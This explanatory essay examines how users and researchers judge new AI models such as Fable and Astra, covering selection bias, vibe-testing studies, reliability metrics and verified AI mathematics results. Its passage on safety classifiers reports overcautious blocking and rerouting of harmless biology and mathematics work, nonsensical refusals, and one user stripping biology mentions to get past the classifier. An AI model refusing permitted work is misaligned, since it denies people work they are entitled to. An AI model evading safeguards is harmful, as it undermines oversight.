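Users disagree partly because their tasks differ in difficulty. The economist Mike Konczal saw no notable improvement for "elder millennial dads" who build their own apps with AI, but said Fable was adding to his technical economics work. Both judgements come from one person, so a difference in skill or temperament cannot explain them. If the older model already does an easy job well, the new one has little room to do better. Willison had the same problem on release day, writing that the challenge with current frontier models is to find tasks they can't do. But difficulty cannot explain Parlmer's verdict, because his problems were hard.

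In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the new model would not be appreciably better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks, but kept using Opus for editing because he thought it was better at that.

The user's skill also matters, though people disagree about how. Mowshowitz argued that weaker programmers benefit less from Fable because their problems don't need it. One of his readers replied that even Opus 4.8 can write subtle bugs, and that a smarter model protects people from them. Both could be right. A beginner who never sees the bugs Fable avoids will benefit from it and still report no difference.

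Experienced users had habits to unlearn. One told Mowshowitz that he was used to restricting an agent's task heavily to allow for its limitations, but that Fable seemed to do better when he pushed it to its limit. Anthropic warned that instructions written for older models were often too prescriptive for Fable. A skilled user who reused old instructions may therefore have seen less improvement than a newcomer who typed a one-line request.

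Other people hardly got to use Fable because its safety classifiers sent many harmless conversations to Opus 4.8. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the switch. The classifiers also switched the philosopher Anders Sandberg to Opus over a paper on the ethics of spreading life through space, apparently because it mentioned bacterial spores, and Kevin Lacker over a question in pure mathematics. A biologist comparing Fable with Opus 4.8 would often have received answers from Opus in both cases. One user deleted thousands of lines from a project to remove every mention of biology, and could then use Fable.

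Anthropic at first silently changed Fable's output for people who were trying to build their own models. It stopped within 48 hours, after complaints. Anyone who tried Fable on machine-learning work in the first two days may have unknowingly judged a deliberately weakened model.

Refusals also led people to try competitors. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that several heavy users there got nonsensical refusals from Fable, became angry with Anthropic and seriously tried OpenAI's Codex, which they ended up preferring to Opus 4.8. Their complaint about Anthropic's product was fair, but it is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do.

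Price divides users in a similar way. Those who pay by the token, unlike those with a generous subscription, have to consider whether Fable is enough of an improvement to justify its price. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, thought Fable was the best model available but too slow and expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), called it "incredible" but said that Opus and several cheaper rivals were good enough for most of the code his team needed. Pietro Schirano's solution was to have Fable write the plan, Codex do the programming, and Fable review the result.

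### The comparison model

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought Fable was very good but a less dramatic change than Anthropic's employees had led him to expect. He suggested this might be because the employees rarely use other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5, and never really used Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, since they already had Mythos. If so, they were comparing Fable with something weaker than the best alternative their customers had.

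Brundage offered this as a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it. It fits Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic and called Fable the biggest step up he had felt "in our models" since Opus 4.5, a comparison that leaves out OpenAI's and Google's models. It fits Karpathy less well, because he had worked outside Anthropic until three weeks earlier and could use whichever models he liked.

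Several outsiders who compared Fable with GPT-5.5 reported a modest gain. Ben Schulz saw a small but real improvement on certain tasks in theoretical physics and mathematics. Patrick Stevens found Fable visibly better than Opus at programming, but GPT-5.5 still routinely found critical bugs in Fable's work. Another user found Fable much better than GPT-5.5 at philosophy, about equal at making slides and, to his surprise, a little worse at search. But one enthusiast rated Fable above GPT-5.5 Pro at almost everything, so the choice of comparison model only partly explains why users' reports differ.

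In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) compares the models he has used and counts three in twelve months that made him "stop and say whoa": Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison's list of three omits Astra. Jozefiak says that before Opus 4.6 he was using AI, and that afterwards he was building an agent that worked while he slept, so his first leap reflects a change in how he worked as well as a new model. His verdict on Astra is more credible than most because he openly likes Claude and runs his whole agent on it.

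Reviewers sometimes barely compare a model with its rivals. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra before its release and concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer. The reviewers were running similar work on Fable and Grok, but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits. They expected the same ways of working to apply to all such models. Their article is good evidence that Astra can do a great deal, but does little to show that it outperforms its rivals.

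### Every's review and its benchmark

Every's seven testers used Fable for a week on coding, writing, business strategy, data analysis and growth. According to Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World*, users at level 7 or 8 of the company's "AI adoption ladder" found the model "paradigm-shifting for their hardest tasks", while users at lower levels struggled to find a use for it.

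This matches what Mowshowitz's contributors said, but the review had only seven testers, so either group may have been just two or three people. The advanced users probably also had the hardest tasks, so the review cannot separate the effect of user skill from that of task difficulty. Every advised its readers to give Fable a large, clearly defined assignment, leave it alone, and check the result carefully, because small requests barely reveal its advantage. Katie Parrott, who co-wrote the review, found it too slow for drafting.

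Every also has its own single-task test, described in its *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026). Proof, the company's document editor, kept crashing because several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document. The model gets the code as it stood in March 2026, without internet access, and has to redesign the part that lets people edit together. Every calibrated its 100-point marking scheme using the results of two human engineers who did the same job.

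| | Effort setting | After the shared opening prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | – | – | 89 and 96 |
| Claude Fable 5 | maximum | Told to build the rewrite, run the tests and audit every rule in its design against the code | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | extra-high | Told to move the rewrite into production, remove the old parts and check the live editor | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | extra-high | Carried out a plan by Opus 4.7, with two challenges over incomplete work | 62.5 |
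| Claude Opus 4.7 | extra-high | Continued under close supervision, then had a fresh review | 33.5 |

Every publishes the opening prompt, the follow-up instructions, the marking scheme and a list of limitations. Each score comes from one selected run, so readers cannot tell how much a model's results vary between runs. Every has not published the graders' original worksheets for the models. It reconstructed each category's scores afterwards so that they would add up to the known totals.

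The conditions favoured Fable in at least two ways. It ran at a higher effort setting than the others, and its follow-up instructions included checking its design systematically, which is close to what earns points in the largest categories. In the reconstructed scores, Fable gets 24 of 25 points for proving that its work is correct, and Opus 4.8 gets 14. GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because it had to work from the plan of a model that scored 33.5.

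Even so, Fable probably did much better than the others on this job, though its lead may not be exactly 28 points. The only published sign of disagreement between graders is a 9-point gap for Opus 4.7, which got 29 points from one AI grader and 38 from another. The test was one rewrite of one company's editor, so it cannot establish how Fable would do on other software.

The size of a leap in the scores also depends on the starting model. Someone who went straight from Opus 4.7 to Fable would see a gain of 57.5 points, but more than half of that gain came with Opus 4.8. Parlmer similarly thought that many of the abilities Anthropic first advertised in Mythos were already in Opus.

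### Research on vibe-testing

Most of these users were vibe-testing, which means judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had done this. The volunteers were recruited through social media, 92% used AI every day, and only 6% were non-technical, so the figure describes enthusiasts. When they judged a model's answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. The survey also found that 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

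The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They included only comparisons that named the models, described at least one concrete test and gave a qualitative judgement. They used language models to help extract and label the individual tests, and checked the results by hand.

They concluded from the survey and the comparisons that vibe-testing has two parts. Users personalize what they test, such as the type of task, how much background to give and how much to leave vague. They also personalize how they judge the answer, for instance by its clarity, tone or ease of reading. Two people can therefore disagree about a model because they gave it different tasks or because they wanted different things from the same answer.

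To see how much this matters, the researchers invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote short programming problems from standard benchmarks as each user might ask them. As a control, the researchers included neutral paraphrases with no personal information. Two models answered every version. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, AI judges chose between the answers from the invented user's point of view.

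For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons with the original problems, but in 94% with the personalized versions. It won 8% with the neutral paraphrases, so rewording alone does not explain the change. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won most comparisons either way, 88% with the original problems and 82% with the personalized ones. Personalization made much less difference in comparisons between two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3.

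The researchers base their explanation on a comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download. GPT-5.1 often gave short answers with little beyond the solution, while the small model explained things like a tutor. Beginners prefer the fuller explanations, but the original problems didn't specify that the user was a beginner. When the prompt included this, GPT-5.1 became much more competitive. So a tester who pastes in a bare question may rank two models in the opposite order from one who explains who is asking.

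The experiment's largest weakness is that it involved no real users. Six graduate students checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems. Agreement was low on the personalized problems, which produced the striking results, and the researchers call that part of the check inconclusive. Some of the shift may therefore come from the AI judges' own preferences. Style also has more influence on short problems that both models can solve than on a job like Schwab's, where success is measured in processor cycles.

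Companies that build products on language models also rely on informal tests, according to *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement. Twelve began by trying the system informally, and one called such checks "irreplaceable", but only three could explain at all clearly what they did. One designer of a creative writing assistant described her result as "based on vibes", even though she ran the same kind of prompt for many characters and used a large spreadsheet to score out of ten how much each answer sounded like a real person.

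Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning what they found into improvements. A tester might call a chatbot patronizing, for example, and the team would believe her but not know whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or something else. Formal scores caused the same problem, because a low score could come from the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or some combination of them.

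Hands-on reports share this difficulty. When a user says that Fable disappointed him, readers rarely learn whether the cause was the model, the harness, an old prompt or a classifier that had rerouted the work to Opus without notice. The interviewers argue that informal checks catch qualities that formal measures miss, and that teams need help making these checks more systematic. One interviewee already did this by trying prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generating many answers with different models and settings for users to rate.

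### Personality and perceived intelligence

A more basic objection is that people may mistake charm for intelligence. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the writer Thane Ruthenis, who thought a company could easily game informal checks of how smart a model feels by giving it a better personality. Ruthenis suspected that this explained most of the affection for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. He himself had found summaries from the research tool Deep Research dense and intelligent until he learned to recognize the "AI slop" in them.

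The worry applies to Fable because many of the people Mowshowitz quotes praise its conversation as well as its work. One called it "a joy to work and converse with". Tonn noticed that it kept claiming to have laughed out loud at his manuscript. He trusted its reading of the plot, which he could check against the text, but was not sure its opinion of the novels was worth anything.

Users sometimes distinguish how pleasant a model is from how capable it is. Arthur found Fable much more pleasant than Opus but saw little difference in ability. Tamay Besiroglu complained that Fable wrote gibberish about his code, such as "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang", because it used code names that it had invented while working and that he didn't know. Others who programmed with Fable admired it despite such habits. One user reported that it had argued him out of a technical belief, whereas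 earlier models had flattered him or replied with bad arguments. Flattery can't explain why he changed his mind, though the change might have been a mistake.

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most of the feedback he saw was negative. He nevertheless credited Astra with very high intelligence, and complained that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Astra also shares the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

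So users can recognize a capable model even when they dislike its manner. Ruthenis worried about the opposite mistake, that a likeable model would seem cleverer than it is, and Astra's reception does not rule that out. Testers can guard against it by choosing a task whose result does not depend on the conversation. For example, Schwab's code ran faster with Fable's two suggestions, although he had thought they were stupid.

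## What one success shows about a success rate

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task at least once. To estimate how often the model succeeds, a reader also needs to know how many attempts people made and why this one reached the public.

### How easily one success turns up

Suppose thirty testers get a new model and each tries five hard prompts, for 150 attempts in all. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that it fails every attempt is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, so the testers are almost certain to see at least one success. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, which is still about 78%.

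A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

| Evidence | Chance with a 5% model | Chance with a 1% model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success somewhere in 150 attempts | 99.95% | 78% | 1.3 for the 5% model |
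| A success on one attempt named in advance | 5% | 1% | 5 for the 5% model |
| Successes on two attempts named in advance | 0.25% | 0.01% | 25 for the 5% model |
| Exactly one success in 150 attempts, with every result published | 0.36% | 34% | 93 for the 1% model |

A reader who starts out thinking the two models equally likely should give the better one a 56% chance after seeing one published success. If the attempts had been named in advance, that chance would be 83% after one success and 96% after two.

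The last row describes the same demonstration as the first, but the reader also knows about the 149 failures. A model with a 5% success rate should produce seven or eight successes in 150 attempts, so one success is strong evidence against that rate. Seven successes would favour the 5% rate by more than 200 to 1.

The example assumes that all prompts are equally hard. In practice they differ, which makes a lone success even more likely. A model that always solves one or two easy prompts out of the 150 and always fails the rest would average about 1%, and somebody would be certain to see a success.

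A few failures are weak evidence too. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a model with no successes in its recorded attempts may still have a success rate above zero. A model with a 5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a tester who sees an older model fail a couple of times can't conclude that it was incapable of the task.

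### Where selection enters

People make choices at four stages before a success reaches a reader:

1. The company chooses who gets early access. Testers with a week can make far more attempts before publishing than testers with an afternoon.
2. Testers choose the prompts, and experienced ones have a good idea of what will produce a striking result.
3. Testers choose which outputs to post. Someone who runs a prompt four times and posts the best result will have a success to show 76% of the time, even if the model succeeds on only 30% of attempts.
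4. Readers choose which posts to pass on. By then the competition includes every user's attempts. If the public makes 10,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand will almost certainly produce a success.

The mathematician Terence Tao described the last two stages in a post about AI and open problems. People whose AI tool makes no progress have little reason to report it, and posts that do are less likely to go viral.

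Models look far more dependable than they are when testers are more likely to post a success than a failure. Suppose testers post half of their successes and one in fifty of their failures. After 150 attempts with the 5% model, they would post about four successes and three failures, so readers would see it succeed in 57% of posts. For the 1% model, the figure would be 20%. Readers would still see that the 5% model is better, but they would greatly overestimate both success rates.

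In mathematics, some people have tried to count AI's failed attempts. Many of the attempts are at the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was new, a database of AI attempts at these problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which AI screened 700 of the problems and experts then classified 13 as addressed. That 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for producing proofs. Only five of the 13 had seemingly new solutions, and for the other eight the AI had found an existing solution in the literature. Also, nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were still open.

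*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" and reports a test that counted every attempt, including failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose 68 open conjectures in advance. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable, solved none.

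Astra's two successes, against none in 68 attempts by the other four models, could easily be luck. But Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again, less systematically and sometimes with a larger budget. On the two conjectures it had already solved, it succeeded in all six attempts at one and all four at the other, and each success cost less than $300. The other models had failed in all eight of their combined attempts at these conjectures. Astra's lead looks real, at least on these two problems.

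In the extra runs, Astra also solved three more conjectures, one of them in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. An announcement of a proof would look the same whether Astra finds it every time or one time in three. It also wouldn't show the cost. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

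Epoch AI (2026) lists solutions from the official single attempts, from its own extra attempts and from outsiders separately on its results page, and counts only the first group towards a model's score. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments that led to them.

Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. People enjoy posting absurd mistakes, especially when the model's maker has just called it brilliant. The arithmetic is the same as for successes. If a model answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 150 attempts is 78%. A screenshot of that mistake proves that the model can fail, but gives almost no idea how often it does.

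### Success once and success every time

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but the chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. Demonstrations are closer to pass@k, because a tester can keep trying until something works. Someone who wants to hand over a routine job and stop checking it needs to know pass^k.

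The two measures can rank models differently. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, agents made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. A Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once, and a Claude Opus model completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks all eight times, and Gemini completed none that consistently. Showing one success per task would make Gemini look slightly better, although a bank would probably prefer Opus for its consistency.

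The 43% figure assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that real tasks vary. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, they gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, but it did so for 47.5% of them. Those tasks account for 71% of its successful attempts. So someone who picked a task at random and watched Opus 5 complete it once would have had fairly good reason to expect it to complete that task again.

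Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, was far less consistent. It succeeded on 51.7% of attempts and completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times. Only about a fifth of its successes came from tasks it never failed. Someone willing to keep retrying could publish a real success by Qwen on about 450 of the 507 tasks, and most viewers would badly overestimate the model.

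This also limits what a tester learns by rerunning a prompt. Two successes in a row favour the 5% model by 25 to 1 only if the two tasks were chosen separately. If a model either can or can't do a particular task, a second success on that task adds little evidence.

The most direct measurement of consistency on simple questions is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). They used widely shared posts mocking AI mistakes to work out which basic skills models lack, then wrote new questions. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

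A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted it without a calculator or other tools, and at least three of them had to get it right. Each surviving question has three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. The benchmark has 136 of these families of four, or 544 questions.

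The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used six runs per question to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four on each version of a question. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet all five could answer at least one version of every question.

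The models' mistakes clustered on certain questions. If they had been spread evenly, a single-try score of about 97% would have led to only about 60% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and on all four tries for 97.5% of questions, so its mistakes were nearly always on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

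This kind of blind spot is hard for an informal tester to find. Among the top twelve models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four versions. Running the original question again would usually miss the problem, so changing a few details would be a better check.

The benchmark also helps explain why a modest improvement can feel like a leap to users. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose from 85.7% to 93.4% on single tries and from 50% to 74% on the stricter measure. Someone who needs correct answers every time would notice a much larger change than someone who asks each question once.

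The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. On the original questions in the final set, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time on one try, below the best models, and nobody tested them repeatedly or on the variants. The grader was an older Google model, which might favour other Google models, but OpenAI's models ranked first and second. Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers that the grader had marked wrong and found only 3% that might be defensible.

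### When one case is enough

Doctors have a similar problem with case reports and have considered when a single case can settle a question. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother held the other nostril shut and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose.

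To show why this one case is convincing, they assume the bead was stuck for two hours, or 720 ten-second periods, and then came out within ten seconds of the treatment. They count half a cure in the two hours before treatment to avoid dividing by zero. The rate of cure during treatment is then 1,440 times the rate before it. If the treatment had done nothing, the bead would have had about a 1 in 720 chance of coming out in those ten seconds.

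They propose two rules based on examples like this. The result should have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, and the treatment should increase the recovery rate more than about tenfold. Other differences between treated and untreated patients can easily produce a twofold effect, but very rarely a tenfold one. The argument works best when the condition is stable and the treatment acts fast. For asthma or migraine, which come and go on their own, doctors usually need a randomised trial.

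Glasziou and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 1,440 because doctors report successes more often than failures. In the only case series they could find, the treatment succeeded in 15 of 19 children. The treatment clearly works, but no one could have known from the first case alone that it fails about a fifth of the time.

A later study gives more reason for caution about the size of striking effects. John Ioannidis and two colleagues searched more than 3,000 medical reviews for treatments that appeared to have at least a fivefold effect, according to Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). KQED reported that further research found a smaller effect more than 90% of the time. This doesn't refute the two rules, because the study's thresholds were looser and Ioannidis said that the effects did not necessarily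 disappear. But when a first result attracts attention because it is so large, the true effect is usually smaller.

Many AI demonstrations meet the conditions for a modest claim. A program doesn't appear unless someone or something writes it, so the background is as stable as it is with a stuck bead, and the model finishes within minutes or hours. We don't need a randomised trial to conclude that Fable built Mollick's travel-time map. But it is much harder to tell whether the map's travel times are right than whether the bead has come out, which everyone in the room can see.

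The claim that a model is a leap over its predecessor is different, because the background is now the older model's success rate. Glasziou and colleagues discuss a similar case, an operation for heartburn. Tests of acid reflux were abnormal in 95% of patients before surgery and in 5% afterwards, so the operation obviously works. But they say that randomised trials are needed to find out whether it works better than drugs.

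Their two rules can still give testers a rough standard for a single prompt. Suppose an older model fails a prompt several times and the new model succeeds on its only try. With the same half correction, the ratio of success rates exceeds ten after six failures. But if the two models were equally good, the one success would be equally likely to fall on any of the runs, and the older model would have to fail 100 times before the probability of this result dropped below 1%.

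Running the new model more than once greatly reduces the total number of runs needed. Three successes in three runs, against seven failures in seven by the older model, satisfy both rules, because chance would give all three successes to the new model only once in 120 times. Ten runs are realistic for a small task, but not for one that takes nine hours. The standard applies only if the tester decides on the runs beforehand and gives both models equally good tools. Mollick says that many earlier models failed his map task, but nobody can do this calculation without knowing the number of runs.

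The rules don't help with smaller claims. If a programmer thinks a new model makes them 20% faster, the effect is far below tenfold, and their speed varies from day to day anyway, like asthma symptoms and unlike a bead stuck in the nose.

### Details that make a report informative

The easiest improvement is to choose the prompt before trying the model. Willison's pelican and raccoon game both meet this standard because he had made the ideas public before Fable existed. A tester with a new idea can post the prompt first and promise to show whatever comes back. Readers then know that a success came from an attempt named in advance, when it might otherwise have been the best of 150.

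Next, the report should count every attempt, including those that the tester abandoned. A short note such as "It worked on the third try" changes what a reader should expect. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds when it is short, because a model that succeeds only 37% of the time will get three out of three about once in twenty. Ten out of ten is much better evidence, because a model would need a success rate of about 74% to do the same. Formal evaluations have the same weakness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published agent scores for coming too often from a single run, and researchers for too rarely saying how many runs they made.

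For a fair comparison, the older model should get the same prompt and as many runs as the new one. It helps to run both on the same day instead of relying on memory of the older model's results from months ago, because its tools have probably improved since.

Finally, somebody other than the tester should check the result, preferably without knowing which system produced it. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) did all this on a larger scale in mathematics. The organizers ran four AI systems on the same ten research problems, with no published solutions, and sent the 39 submissions to expert referees, two or three for each. One system solved a problem by a new route that impressed the referees. But they also noticed that the AI solutions tended to skip over the hardest steps, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the results they needed. The solutions usually worked through the routine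 steps in meticulous detail, so a tester who skims such a proof will mostly see the careful parts.

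## Demonstrations whose results can be checked

Readers can check some mathematical results themselves, whereas the organizers of First Proof needed two or three specialists to judge each submission. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Readers can check the formula Alpöge posted, so it hardly matters that his employer sells Fable.

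### The Jacobian conjecture

The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule is locally reversible if, close to any starting point, different inputs always give different outputs. Mathematicians test for this with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule is locally reversible. The conjecture was that a rule with such a determinant must also be reversible as a whole, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

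Other kinds of rule can break this pattern. On a plan of a car park seen from above, neighbouring spots on a spiral ramp have different positions, but a spot has the same position as the one directly above it, one floor up. According to the conjecture, rules built from polynomials could never behave like the ramp.

Fable's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three outputs are:

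- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The first check takes some calculus or a line of code in an algebra program, and the second takes only arithmetic. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had a computer check the whole argument by 20 July.

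Finding the formula was much harder, as Tao explained in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have about 1,300 terms that vary with x, y and z, and all of them must cancel. Each of the three outputs has at most 120 coefficients, so at most 360 can be adjusted to make that happen. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a formula.

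Mathematicians soon worked out why the formula exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three inputs share one output. This explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show how Fable found the formula.

People had failed to settle the conjecture for 87 years, so this result is much better evidence of a new ability than Mollick's map. But without a record of earlier models' attempts, it doesn't show that Fable was the first model capable of it. The conjecture also remains open in two dimensions.

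The check doesn't depend on trusting the model. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that nobody had found one.

### Proofs that need experts or computers

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew arrangements with slightly more than n such pairs, and conjectured that the maximum could never grow much faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, with a proof that is easier to check than most. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has more than n^1.014 such pairs.

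Erdős's conjecture implies that any fixed exponent above 1 must eventually be too high, so even an exponent this small disproves it. A reader cannot confirm the result by plugging in three points, so nine outside mathematicians went through the proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that if a human had submitted it, he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. A week after the announcement, other researchers adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder.

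The other option is a proof checker such as Lean, although people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. This is sometimes easy. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's public library, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) thought there was little room for rigging it (*On mass-produced math*). Longer statements with many custom definitions need closer reading.

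### What a correct proof leaves unknown

According to Futurism, OpenAI called the unit distance result the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". Mathematicians could check from the proof that the problem was solved, but not whether the model solved it autonomously, how many other problems OpenAI tried, or what the attempts cost.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so others can check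 the mathematics without relying on the company.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the effort. They reached the proof in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. According to company figures quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the open Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems", including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

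Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would come to about $6.5 million. The real cost is unknown because OpenAI used an unreleased model.

How much humans contributed is the hardest part to determine. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realized that one of the rumours had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions and got no answer.

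OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this by reading the proof. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour was useful, because someone who believes a problem has just been solved has a much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it than someone who knows only that people have failed for 90 years. Willison compared this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for an agent to find it.

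OpenAI's announcements have varied in how much they disclose about failed attempts. In August it published "a selection of ten results" from an early version of Astra and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that humans then prepared the manuscripts with the model. The $2,000 seems to cover only the problems that Astra solved. A writer for Understanding AI noted in a comment there that OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned failed attempts, and guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried.

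In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time the number of problems attempted was available. Leech and colleagues put it at about 4,000, so about 9% of the problems attempted led to a result. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of those attempted. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result would be about eleven times higher.

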